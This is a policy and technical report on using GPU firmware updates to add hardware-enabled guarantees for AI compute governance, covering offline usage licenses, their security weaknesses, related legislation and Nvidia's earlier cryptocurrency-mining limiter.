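# Hardware-enabled guarantees by GPU firmware update, compared with dedicated chips

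## What hardware-enabled guarantees are and how GPU firmware is protected

A hardware-enabled guarantee is an assurance about the use of AI chips that rests on security features in the hardware, so that outsiders do not have to trust the owner's claims. A developer might want to show a regulator that it has trained no model above an agreed size, or two rival governments might want the same assurance from each other. The chips are mostly GPUs, here meaning the data-center chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Some laws already base duties on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes a systemic risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of such chips). Yet Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches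 of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures from developers and have no independent technical means of checking them.

Many proposals for closing this gap call for new hardware, which takes years to design, manufacture and install. Data centers are already full of GPUs with security features that their makers added for commercial reasons, and a firmware update alone might let the owners of these GPUs give useful guarantees. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's own small processors and controls how the device starts and operates. A manufacturer can issue a new version without anyone altering the chip. Whether an update is enough depends on what a guarantee requires and on what stops an owner from reinstalling the old firmware.

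### The two parts of a flexHEG

Firmware-based guarantees are usually compared with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposal for purpose-built hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a flexHEG with two components. A guarantee processor observes an AI chip's use and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the guarantee processor against physical tampering.

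In the fullest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It records the chip's work, exchanges authenticated messages with the guarantee processors of other chips, and issues a signed receipt for the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a count of operations. Devices A, B and C contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to an intermediate result, and the processors combine the three receipts into one for X + Y + Z. They can then reduce that receipt to one stating only that the result took fewer than L FLOP. A regulator can therefore confirm that the total is below L without learning the exact figure or the design of the model.

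All of this fails if the owner can open the case and reset the counter, so the enclosure must guard against tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps visible traces of any intrusion. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion in progress and make the device erase its secret keys or permanently disable itself. Erasing the keys matters because anyone who extracted them could sign false statements in the device's name.

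"Flexible" means that the parties to an agreement can change the rules the guarantee processor checks without replacing any hardware, because the processor runs general-purpose code.

### From the memo of 2024 to the report of 2025

The idea of putting governance functions on chips is older than the term "hardware-enabled guarantees". *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. As a stopgap, CNAS proposed first using firmware updates to add an early form of the license to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper evidence would follow, with full tamper-proofing as the goal for later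 generations of chips.

The flexHEG concept comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, describes its central capability as a cryptographically certified layer of firmware that would run on a high-performance chip and check compliance with rules from a multilateral process. There must be no practical way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. Most of the engineering in the memo serves the first of these conditions: a secure processor in a sealed chassis, trustworthy inputs such as a protected clock, a self-disabling mechanism, and a power source that keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine.

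An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), followed on August 23, 2024. It developed the concept into a design and added a procedure for updates. The secure processor (the report's name for the guarantee processor) would accept new firmware only if k of n authorized parties had signed it. It might also stop the chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Owners could always fall back on a permanently approved baseline, such as a cap on cluster size, so that the parties could not tighten the rules without limit. A prototype was already under way, built from off-the-shelf parts at less than $5,000 per unit, though its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then opened a funding round for this research with *SFF-2024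 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), and referred applicants to the memo and the interim report.

The fullest account is a three-part report from April 2025, commissioned by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Part I, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, is an overview, and Part II covers the technical options. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers uses between states.

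Whether a firmware-only scheme counts as a flexHEG depends on the definition. Appendix A of Part I describes Dalrymple's original vision of a device that enforces an internationally agreed ruleset by itself, has bug-free software, cannot be defeated by physical tampering, and works without any authority needing to know where it is. Firmware on an ordinary GPU does not meet this definition. It also fails the memo's first condition, because a standard GPU has no enclosure that would disable it under attack.

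In the same appendix, Petrie and colleagues widen the definition of a flexHEG because they came to think that key parts of the vision were technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions. Under the wider definition, a flexHEG may be used only for verification. Its owner may choose to send some information to others, or a government may require the owner to do so, and occasional physical inspections can make up for imperfect tamper protection. Petrie and colleagues still aim for a transparent and updateable system.

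It is less clear whether a GPU with updated firmware counts as a flexHEG. Part I describes a flexHEG as a guarantee processor together with an enclosure, and firmware can supply only the processor, so firmware alone is best regarded as half of a flexHEG. Part I also recommends research into whether a firmware update could let existing processors in AI chips act as the guarantee processor without hardware changes, and separate research into seals and cameras that would make installed chips tamper-evident. A GPU with both the firmware and the tamper-evident protection would plausibly qualify as an early and rather weak flexHEG, provided that outsiders could inspect the firmware, which today is mostly proprietary.

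### Four places for a guarantee mechanism

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four places where the checking logic can sit, and the choice trades security against speed of deployment.

- Software runs on the server's ordinary processors and records what the GPUs do. Confidential computing, a form of hardware-protected execution that encrypts a workload and attests to the environment it started in, makes such records hard to fake.
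- Firmware runs on small processors inside the GPU or on neighboring components. It has close access to the chip's state, and an owner cannot replace it as freely as software.
- Retrofitted hardware is a separate device that technicians add to an existing server, such as a plug-in card or a substitute network card. In the "interlock" design this device sits on the main path for data.
- Integrated hardware is circuitry that the chip's designer builds into the chip or its circuit board. It offers the best security and the best access to data, but nobody can add it to a chip that already exists.

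Software and firmware are the quickest to deploy, but they are limited to the protection the device shipped with. For firmware, that protection is a series of checks during start-up.

### How a GPU checks its firmware

Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU released in late 2022, is a useful example because both Nvidia and outsiders have described how it starts up. A small unit called the Foundation Security Processor starts early and goes through its own secure boot. Nvidia's driver, a program on the host computer, then sends firmware for a second unit, the GPU System Processor, which initializes the GPU and manages its resources. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of the security design of these GPUs, the security processor checks the digital signatures on the firmware files before it launches the main part of the firmware.

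This signature check is the core of secure boot. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and signs it with a private key that no one else holds. The device needs only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If an owner edits the firmware, the GPU will therefore not run it.

Secure boot is vulnerable to physical attack. In the most common attack, according to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a device without defenses, this makes the check wrongly pass. Designers can counter this "glitching" by repeating the important steps and comparing the results, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

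Signatures also don't expire on their own. Two-year-old firmware still has a valid signature even if attackers have since discovered a flaw in it, so an owner could load the old version to exploit that flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. The device keeps a version number in secure memory that can only increase, and it runs only firmware with a higher number. The manufacturer can retire every earlier release by raising the stored number. Petrie and Aarne treat this as a feature that some devices have in addition to secure boot, so anyone planning a firmware-only scheme would need to confirm that each component involved has it.

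A GPU also needs its own identity so that others can trust its reports. Edgeless Systems, a vendor of confidential-computing software, explains that every H100 has a unique private key, which Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip during production, and that Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the corresponding public key. This device key stays inside the GPU and authenticates its reports, while Nvidia holds a separate key for signing firmware.

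The last step is attestation, a signed report on the device's state. While it boots, the GPU hashes its firmware and keeps the results as "measurements". Secure boot blocks firmware without a valid signature, and the measurements record which validly signed version started. According to both Nvidia and ACM Queue, an H100 in confidential-computing mode first performs a secure and measured boot, then opens an encrypted session with the driver, which runs in a protected area of the host's processor, and then provides the signed measurements. A verifier checks the signature against the device's certificate, checks that the certificate comes from Nvidia, and compares the measurements with the published values for the expected firmware.

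A valid attestation report establishes that a genuine GPU started with known firmware. It does not cover the programs that ran on the GPU afterwards, which are what most rules about AI concern. The report can be trusted only if the device key has stayed secret, and on a GPU without a secure enclosure, only the chip itself protects that key from someone with laboratory equipment.

### Why only the manufacturer can issue an update

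Because of secure boot, a GPU will not run new firmware without the manufacturer's signature, so a regulator and a willing data-center owner could not carry out a firmware-only scheme on their own. Outsiders would also struggle to write the code, because the designs are generally proprietary. Petrie and Aarne conclude that firmware changes would likely need substantial help from chip designers. They add that several companies make the components that surround an AI chip, so the maker of a network card, for example, could sign new firmware for its own part without the GPU designer's involvement.

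On an installed GPU, a single company decides what counts as valid firmware, whereas the flexHEG design uses a quorum. The company could issue an update that requires further signatures from regulators or foreign governments, but it could also sign a later version that drops the requirement. Governments that distrust the manufacturer, or the country where it is based, would have no technical protection against that.

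A signature also doesn't install the new firmware on the GPU. On Hopper, the driver supplies the main firmware at start-up, so an owner who keeps an old driver will normally keep the old firmware too. The rollback counter doesn't prevent this on a machine that has never received the update, because nothing has advanced the counter. Attestation helps because the report identifies the firmware version in use, so a regulator or treaty partner can insist on the new one. This works only with owners who have agreed to submit reports or are legally required to.

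### Verification and enforcement

Verification means showing what a chip did, while enforcement means preventing forbidden uses of it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, describe verification as producing highly reliable evidence about claims. For example, a developer might want to prove that it has not trained a model above some limit. Using what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, it would produce receipts for all the workloads in its data centers, show that none of them contributed to a forbidden training run, and show that together they use up the chips' full capacity. This procedure would not stop the developer from starting a forbidden run, but the run would leave some of the chips' capacity unaccounted for.

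An example of enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip stops computing unless it holds a signed, unused license. This prevents violations or stops them soon after they begin.

Petrie and Aarne point out that software on the host can verify compliance but cannot enforce it, because a developer can always run other software that lacks the checks. Firmware is better suited to enforcement because secure boot keeps the owner from installing its own version. They sketch a way to combine the two, in which the firmware needs occasional authorization to keep the chip running and an authority grants it only after auditors have received evidence of compliance.

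*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes signed certificates for workloads from tamper-proof chips that are "compliance-locked", meaning that they will not run a forbidden workload. Certificates don't cover undeclared clusters, because no one requests them from a hidden data center, whereas a locked chip would still block forbidden workloads there. However, the chip would have to be tamper-proof, which the paper describes as a major technical challenge with serious trade-offs.

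### Covert and overt adversaries

How much protection a scheme needs depends on who might attack it. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it can avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars so that they wrongly passed their tests. An AI developer with similar intentions would have to involve few people for fear of whistleblowers. It would favor firmware flaws that allow plausible deniability, and it would tamper with no more chips than it could report to inspectors as lost. A state can also be a covert adversary, with hundreds of specialists and perhaps a role in designing the hardware meant to constrain it.

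An overt adversary does not mind being detected. The standard example is a state that has decided to abandon an AI treaty and assigns thousands of experts to unlock its chips.

Verification only has to withstand covert adversaries, because a state that openly breaks a treaty has no further use for false evidence. Tamper evidence is then enough, as long as someone inspects the chips. Ansari argues that governance hardware in general should meet this standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than be absolutely tamper-proof. That seems right for verification, but enforcement may have to hold against an owner who no longer cares about broken seals. Against such an owner, the device must disable itself before the attacker gets through, which requires a tamper-responsive enclosure. Seals and cameras can make an installed GPU tamper-evident, but a firmware update cannot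 add that enclosure.

### Why scalable attacks matter most

For most rules about AI, defeating a single chip gains an attacker almost nothing. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a restricted export version. An attacker who wants to hide or unlock a training run like these has to defeat thousands of chips, so the cost of defeating each additional chip matters more than the cost of defeating the first. The total cost is roughly F + c·n, where F is the cost of developing the attack, c is the cost of repeating it on each chip, and n is the number of chips.

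For a physical attack, c is substantial. If, for illustration, a technician needed two working days to open, modify and reassemble one GPU, then 16,000 GPUs would take 32,000 working days, or about 128 people for a year. A large state could supply that labor but would have trouble hiding it. If a tenth of the chips in a data center show signs of tampering and inspectors examine 50 at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.9^50, or about half a percent (assuming they recognize tampering when they see it). If the attacker has altered only one of 16,000 chips, the same inspection will almost certainly miss it, but one altered chip hardly matters for a rule about large training runs.

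A scalable attack is one in which c is close to zero. A flaw in the firmware, an error in the logic that classifies workloads, or a stolen signing key may cost a great deal to find or obtain, but the attacker can then use it on every chip of the same kind at almost no further cost. The calculation above does not apply to such an attack, and seals would not reveal it because it leaves no physical marks. This is why Petrie and Aarne ask that a flexHEG be secure against non-invasive attacks but only resistant to invasive ones. The main exception is theft, because an intruder who wants to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may need to break only one device.

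A firmware-only guarantee is especially exposed to scalable attacks, because large numbers of GPUs run identical code. The manufacturer can fix a newly discovered flaw in a new version and use the rollback counter to block the old one, but this protects only the GPUs whose owners install the update, and an owner who has been exploiting the flaw has a strong incentive not to. The security module that CNAS proposed would shut down a chip with outdated firmware. On a GPU without such a module, the installed firmware would have to contain its own expiry date, and the flaw might well let the owner disable the expiry date.

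## A usage license enforced by a firmware update

Offline licensing is among the simplest guarantees that new firmware could add to a GPU already in use. The firmware counts how long the GPU has been working and stops it when the count reaches the limit in the current license, without needing to inspect what the GPU is computing. CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, both proposed such licenses in January 2024, largely to help the United States enforce its export limits on AI chips. A stolen or smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out, and in an emergency a regulator could halt other chips by withholding new licenses.

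Neither proposal detailed a particular design. Petrie (2024) did so in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He kept the design as small as possible so that a manufacturer could deliver it within a year, ideally as an update to chips it had already sold. Approved owners should hardly notice it, and better-protected hardware should later be able to accept the same licenses.

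### What a license contains and how the GPU uses it

A license is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own ID. The regulator signs the file with a private key, so an owner cannot forge or alter one. After secure boot, the GPU goes through four steps.

1. When the GPU starts, or when it has used up a license, the firmware looks for a new one in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. A license is valid if it names this GPU, has a higher ID than any license used before, grants a plausible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and carries the regulator's signature.
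2. If there is no valid license, the GPU sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until it arrives.
3. If there is a valid license, the firmware records its ID as used and then adds its allowance to a meter.
4. While the GPU runs, the meter counts down. At zero the GPU halts, and the firmware returns to step 1.

The firmware needs the regulator's public key to check the signature. Petrie includes this key in the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature on the file also protects the key.

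The rule about license IDs saves memory, because the GPU has to store only the highest ID used so far instead of a list of every license. It also means that an owner who uses license 12 before license 11 can never use license 11.

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles as the unit because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show whether a GPU is doing a large training run or other work. A license in cycles can switch a GPU on or off, but it can't express a rule such as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licenses with FLOP quotas, which come closer to such rules but need firmware that counts operations reliably.

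Designers can also choose what happens at zero. Petrie's GPU stops completely, whereas *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that continues at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity would disrupt an honest owner less if a license is late, but a dishonest owner might still find thousands of slowed chips useful.

None of this requires a network connection. The owner of an isolated cluster could collect the device IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and carry the licenses back on a storage device. In an ordinary data center, software could do most of this automatically. Petrie would leave the licensing decisions to a regulator, because the manufacturer might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute the signed licenses from its existing servers, so the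 regulator wouldn't have to run much infrastructure.

### The security features it needs, and whether the H100 has them

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. One is secure boot with rollback protection, without which an owner could load firmware that has no license check. The other is non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily modify, where the GPU can store its device ID and its record of used licenses. He gives medium importance to attestation, redundant usage meters, and tamper evidence or tamper-proofing.

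Most of the public evidence about the H100 comes from Nvidia. In its product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the GPU, NVIDIA (2024) describes a component called the CEC, which authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware ROM (the memory that holds its start-up code) before the GPU can boot from it. The company says the CEC also supports rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation. Rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere the owner can't reset it, so Petrie infers that the H100 has secure non-volatile memory.

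Later documents are consistent with this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware mechanisms prevent changes to firmware between loading and the next reset. This would help protect a usage meter while it runs. According to a note in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, users of its Secure AI features who have version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for HGX Hopper, its multi-GPU server platform, are "not supported" in going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. It is unclear from this wording whether the hardware blocks the older versions.

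The most important question the public documents leave open is how much of the secure memory is free. Petrie suggests using fuses, the same kind of one-way memory that holds the firmware version. A chip can burn a fuse once and never restore it. He guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be unused. If the real number is close to ten, the basic design is barely practical.

It is also unclear where the version counter is stored. Nvidia attributes rollback protection to the CEC. If the protected memory holding the counter is in the CEC and not inside the GPU chip, license firmware on the GPU would have to reach it over wiring on the card, which is easier to interfere with than signals inside a chip.

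The product brief describes protection for the firmware ROM, but this does not by itself establish that the firmware Nvidia's driver loads at start-up has the same rollback protection. The license check might therefore have to go into the ROM, which holds only one megabyte on this card, or the code in the ROM would have to enforce a minimum version for everything loaded later. Petrie acknowledges that the difficulty of the work depends on details of chip architecture that manufacturers do not publish.

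### How long 100 fuses last

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A GPU running at 2 GHz would use these up in 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days. Nvidia lists a base clock of 1,080 MHz and a boost clock of 1,785 MHz for the H100 NVL, so the same license would last 10.7 days at the base clock and 6.5 days at the boost clock.

Suppose that each license uses up one fuse and that 100 fuses are free. At 2 GHz, the GPU can then run for 100 × 5.8 days, or about 1.6 years, after which it can never accept another license. A GPU with a working life of five years would need licenses of about 18 days each, or 3.2 × 10^15 cycles. The result is very sensitive to the number of free fuses:

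| Free fuses | License length for a five-year life | Clock cycles per license at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 37 days | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18 days | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| 500 | 3.7 days | 6.3 × 10^14 |

License length determines how quickly a regulator can stop a GPU. With 18-day licenses, a regulator that stops issuing them may have to wait 18 days for the last GPU to halt. If 16,000 GPUs each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a plausible rate for H100s in training, they perform about 10^25 FLOP in that time. A developer who had just loaded new licenses could therefore complete a training run at the AI Act's threshold after the regulator had decided to stop it.

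The table also assumes that the GPUs never restart. In Petrie's design, a GPU that loses power loses the rest of its current license, because the meter is not in protected memory. A GPU that restarts once a week therefore burns at least one fuse a week, so 100 fuses last less than two years however long the licenses are. Preserving the remaining license through a restart would require non-volatile memory that the firmware can rewrite but an outsider cannot, and it is not publicly known whether the H100 has any to spare.

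Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At each start, the GPU generates a request containing fresh random data. The owner passes it to the regulator, whose server can sign it immediately if the GPU is on an approved list. An old authorization doesn't match a new request, so the GPU needs no record of past licenses and uses no fuses. However, every restart depends on an answer from the regulator. An outage at the regulator would leave restarted GPUs idle, and the staff of an isolated cluster would have to carry messages back and forth for each restart. This still looks like the more practical version for GPUs that restart often.

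### Weaknesses and countermeasures

Rollback protection blocks firmware older than the licensing update only after someone advances the GPU's version counter. Petrie proposes advancing the counter at the factory on new chips and asking existing owners to advance it when they install the update, with an attestation report as proof. If the report does not already include the counter's value, the manufacturer could add it.

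Flaws in the licensing firmware itself are more dangerous, because they allow attacks that can be repeated on many GPUs, and a fix protects only the GPUs whose owners install it. Petrie mostly recommends preventive measures, including thorough testing before each release and reviews by researchers independent of the manufacturer, which may prioritize low cost and few disruptions for customers. He also suggests rewarding people who report flaws privately, perhaps through DARPA, the American defense research agency. A regulator could also refuse new licenses to GPUs with outdated firmware. This would pressure owners to update unless they had found a flaw that let them use their GPUs without a license.

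License reuse is a problem mainly when the record of used licenses is stored in ordinary flash memory, which an owner can usually rewrite. A cryptographic signature on the record would stop simple forgeries, but an owner could still restore an earlier, genuine copy. Fuses and fresh requests both solve this. Each GPU also needs an ID that is very hard to change, so that an owner can't use one license on thousands of GPUs. The H100's fused identity key could probably be the basis for this ID.

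Stockpiling is harder to rule out because honest owners also need some spare licenses. Petrie wants GPUs to store several so that late deliveries don't interrupt work, but every spare license delays the effect of a halt. With one 18-day license in use and two in reserve, a GPU could run for up to 54 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that earlier licenses have been used before it grants more, which would limit the reserve but not eliminate it. Under the alternative with fresh requests, owners could not build up a reserve.

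An attacker with physical access might tamper with the signals that feed the usage meter, so that the meter undercounts. Petrie considers this difficult to prevent in general. The firmware can compare several readings, and a mismatch must carry a real penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance. An owner might also find a way to use the GPU that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, or disable the halt. Tying the comparison to operations that the GPU must perform often would make it harder to avoid. Petrie says only that the defenses for the halt depend on the implementation, so this part of the design remains unfinished.

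Stolen signing keys would defeat the scheme on a large scale. An owner with the regulator's private key could issue valid licenses for any number of GPUs. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that stealing one key is not enough. The manufacturer's key is at least as sensitive, since whoever holds it can make altered firmware appear genuine. An employee of the manufacturer could do similar damage by adding a backdoor. Recovery from either theft is slow. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing it takes another firmware update, which an owner who benefits from the stolen key has reason to refuse.

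An attacker could glitch, or physically interfere with, the signature check on a licensing GPU's firmware or the one on each license. Repeated checks and inspections for tampering help to protect both. Glitching is also hard to scale, because secure boot repeats its check at every start and a method that works only occasionally in a laboratory may be of little use across thousands of GPUs that have to train together. Petrie concludes that a firmware-only scheme could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. That seems reasonable for physical attacks, though he offers no test on an H100. It does not hold for attacks that use a firmware flaw or a stolen key, which can be scaled.

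An owner can also deceive the regulator without tampering with the GPU. The design doesn't check location, and a license is a file that anyone can forward, so a front company could apply for licenses in one country and send them to GPUs in another. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia, and such intermediaries might well look like legitimate applicants. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to find missing chips, which the regulator would then stop licensing. Offline licensing is therefore more effective against theft than against smuggling aided by the registered owner, unless the regulator can separately confirm where the chips are.

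### Why owners of existing GPUs can decline the update

A new GPU can leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and its version counter already advanced. A GPU already in a data center has neither, and the design gives the manufacturer no way to force the update. Until the owner installs it, the GPU keeps working without a license or time limit.

Petrie prefers a law that compels owners to update. Where that is impossible, he proposes making the update a condition of benefits such as the warranty and "presumption of approval", a status under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of American export controls, normally approves a buyer's applications for more chips. In both cases owners would prove through attestation that they had installed the new firmware and advanced the counter.

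These incentives should work fairly well on large cloud companies, which own most AI chips and keep buying more. Nvidia has recently shown that a manufacturer can impose such conditions. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company will require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips. That condition only involves reporting, though, and customers may resist a condition that lets a regulator switch off their hardware.

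The incentives have almost no effect on owners of smuggled GPUs, who have no approval status to protect, are unlikely to make warranty claims, and know that an honest application for a license would expose them. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Chips already there would keep running on their old firmware, so a licensing update released today would mostly affect the smuggling of chips that manufacturers have yet to sell.

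The manufacturer needs an incentive as well, since nobody else can sign the firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could let it sell license-controlled chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. This might be worth a lot to Nvidia. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026, and has told investors to expect no more revenue from China. But the incentive only works if the government accepts a license check as a substitute for a ban, and Congress was moving toward tighter restrictions at the end of 2026.

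### The estimates of 2024 and what followed

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, deployment to new and existing chips could follow within 12 months, compared with two to four years for a more secure version in hardware. He called the development figures rough because he had no access to the chip designs. He was optimistic partly because Nvidia had already restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs in 2021. He thought that was probably harder, since the restriction had to distinguish mining from other work.

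The 12 months ended in 2025, but the literature from that year still treats offline licensing as a proposal. In April, Petrie and Aarne wrote only that it "may be possible" to create firmware for existing chips that needs occasional authorization. In May, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discussed how licenses "could be implemented". In June, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* said that licensing would depend on manufacturers building the necessary capabilities into future hardware, and that this would likely require a regulation or a treaty. It also warned that well-resourced actors might be able to tamper with a firmware version.

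A manufacturer could have built a prototype without announcing it, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence about technical difficulty and better evidence about incentives. Petrie's estimates are of the time needed after a manufacturer decides to start work, and they remain untested as long as no manufacturer is known to have made that decision.

### Representative Foster's licensing bill

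A law could supply the missing incentive. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, has said he will propose one. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was preparing a bill that would require American regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from booting without a proper license under export controls.

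Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the act would let the authorities locate chips but not disable those that turn up in the wrong place. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

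Foster discussed licensing again in an interview with MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and each GPU would have to verify its license before it could connect.

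The word "connect" could describe quite different systems. Petrie's GPU stops when its allowance runs out, whether or not it has a network connection. A check made only when a GPU joins a network might not affect an isolated cluster or stop a GPU that is already running. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether licenses would expire, who would issue them, or whether the requirement would cover GPUs sold before the law took effect. If it did, Congress could require American owners to install new firmware, the legal compulsion Petrie had in mind, but it could not easily compel owners abroad.

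Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The reported assurance was about tracking where chips are, so it does not show that Nvidia could or would add a license check to GPUs it has already sold.

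## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has already shipped GPUs with software that limits what their owners can do with them. From February 2021, new cards in its GeForce line for gamers mined Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, at about half their normal speed. Petrie cited this limiter as a reason to expect Nvidia could build a usage license quickly. The limiter's history also shows how long such a restriction lasted when owners could earn money by removing it.

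### How driver, firmware and chip worked together

Until 2022, miners earned Ethereum by computing hashes on GPUs. A card's income depended on its hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a top-end RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet while gamers found stores sold out.

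In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced on Nvidia's blog that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs. Nvidia had a commercial reason to separate the gaming and mining markets. After an earlier boom, miners had flooded the second-hand market with gaming cards, and Smith and Cutress note that this had hurt the company.

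The code that recognized mining was in the driver, on the owner's computer, so Nvidia relied on signature checks to stop owners from editing it. *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that the company told PC Gamer a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

Ethereum mining was easy to recognize. It consists almost entirely of random memory accesses, and memory bandwidth limits its speed, which sets it apart from games and even from most other computing (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other work on the RTX 3060. The driver also checked for signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor or with only a narrow connection to the rest of the computer.

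Smith and Cutress predicted the limiter's main weakness before the RTX 3060 went on sale. Miners had to defeat only one driver, which every owner of the card could then install.

### From release to removal

The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021, and within three weeks Nvidia had partly undone its own limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes how the company gave developers a driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiter code. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by accident and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating online. The cards accepted these copies because Nvidia's signature was genuine, and the driver had no expiry date. Some other checks still worked, including the one on the width of the connection.

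Nvidia could fix this only on cards it had not yet sold. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or later, which was newer than the developer driver despite its lower number. Nvidia did not explain how it enforced the requirement. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) made an educated guess that the company had blown one or two fuses in the chip to set a minimum firmware version, and that this firmware refused older drivers. If he is right, Nvidia used much the same chain of checks a firmware-based license would need.

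Nvidia then extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would not apply to cards people had already bought. Smith suspected that the label was partly a legal necessity, because Nvidia was adding a restriction that the original versions of these cards lacked. Limiting older cards would also have been technically difficult, because their owners could keep the drivers they had.

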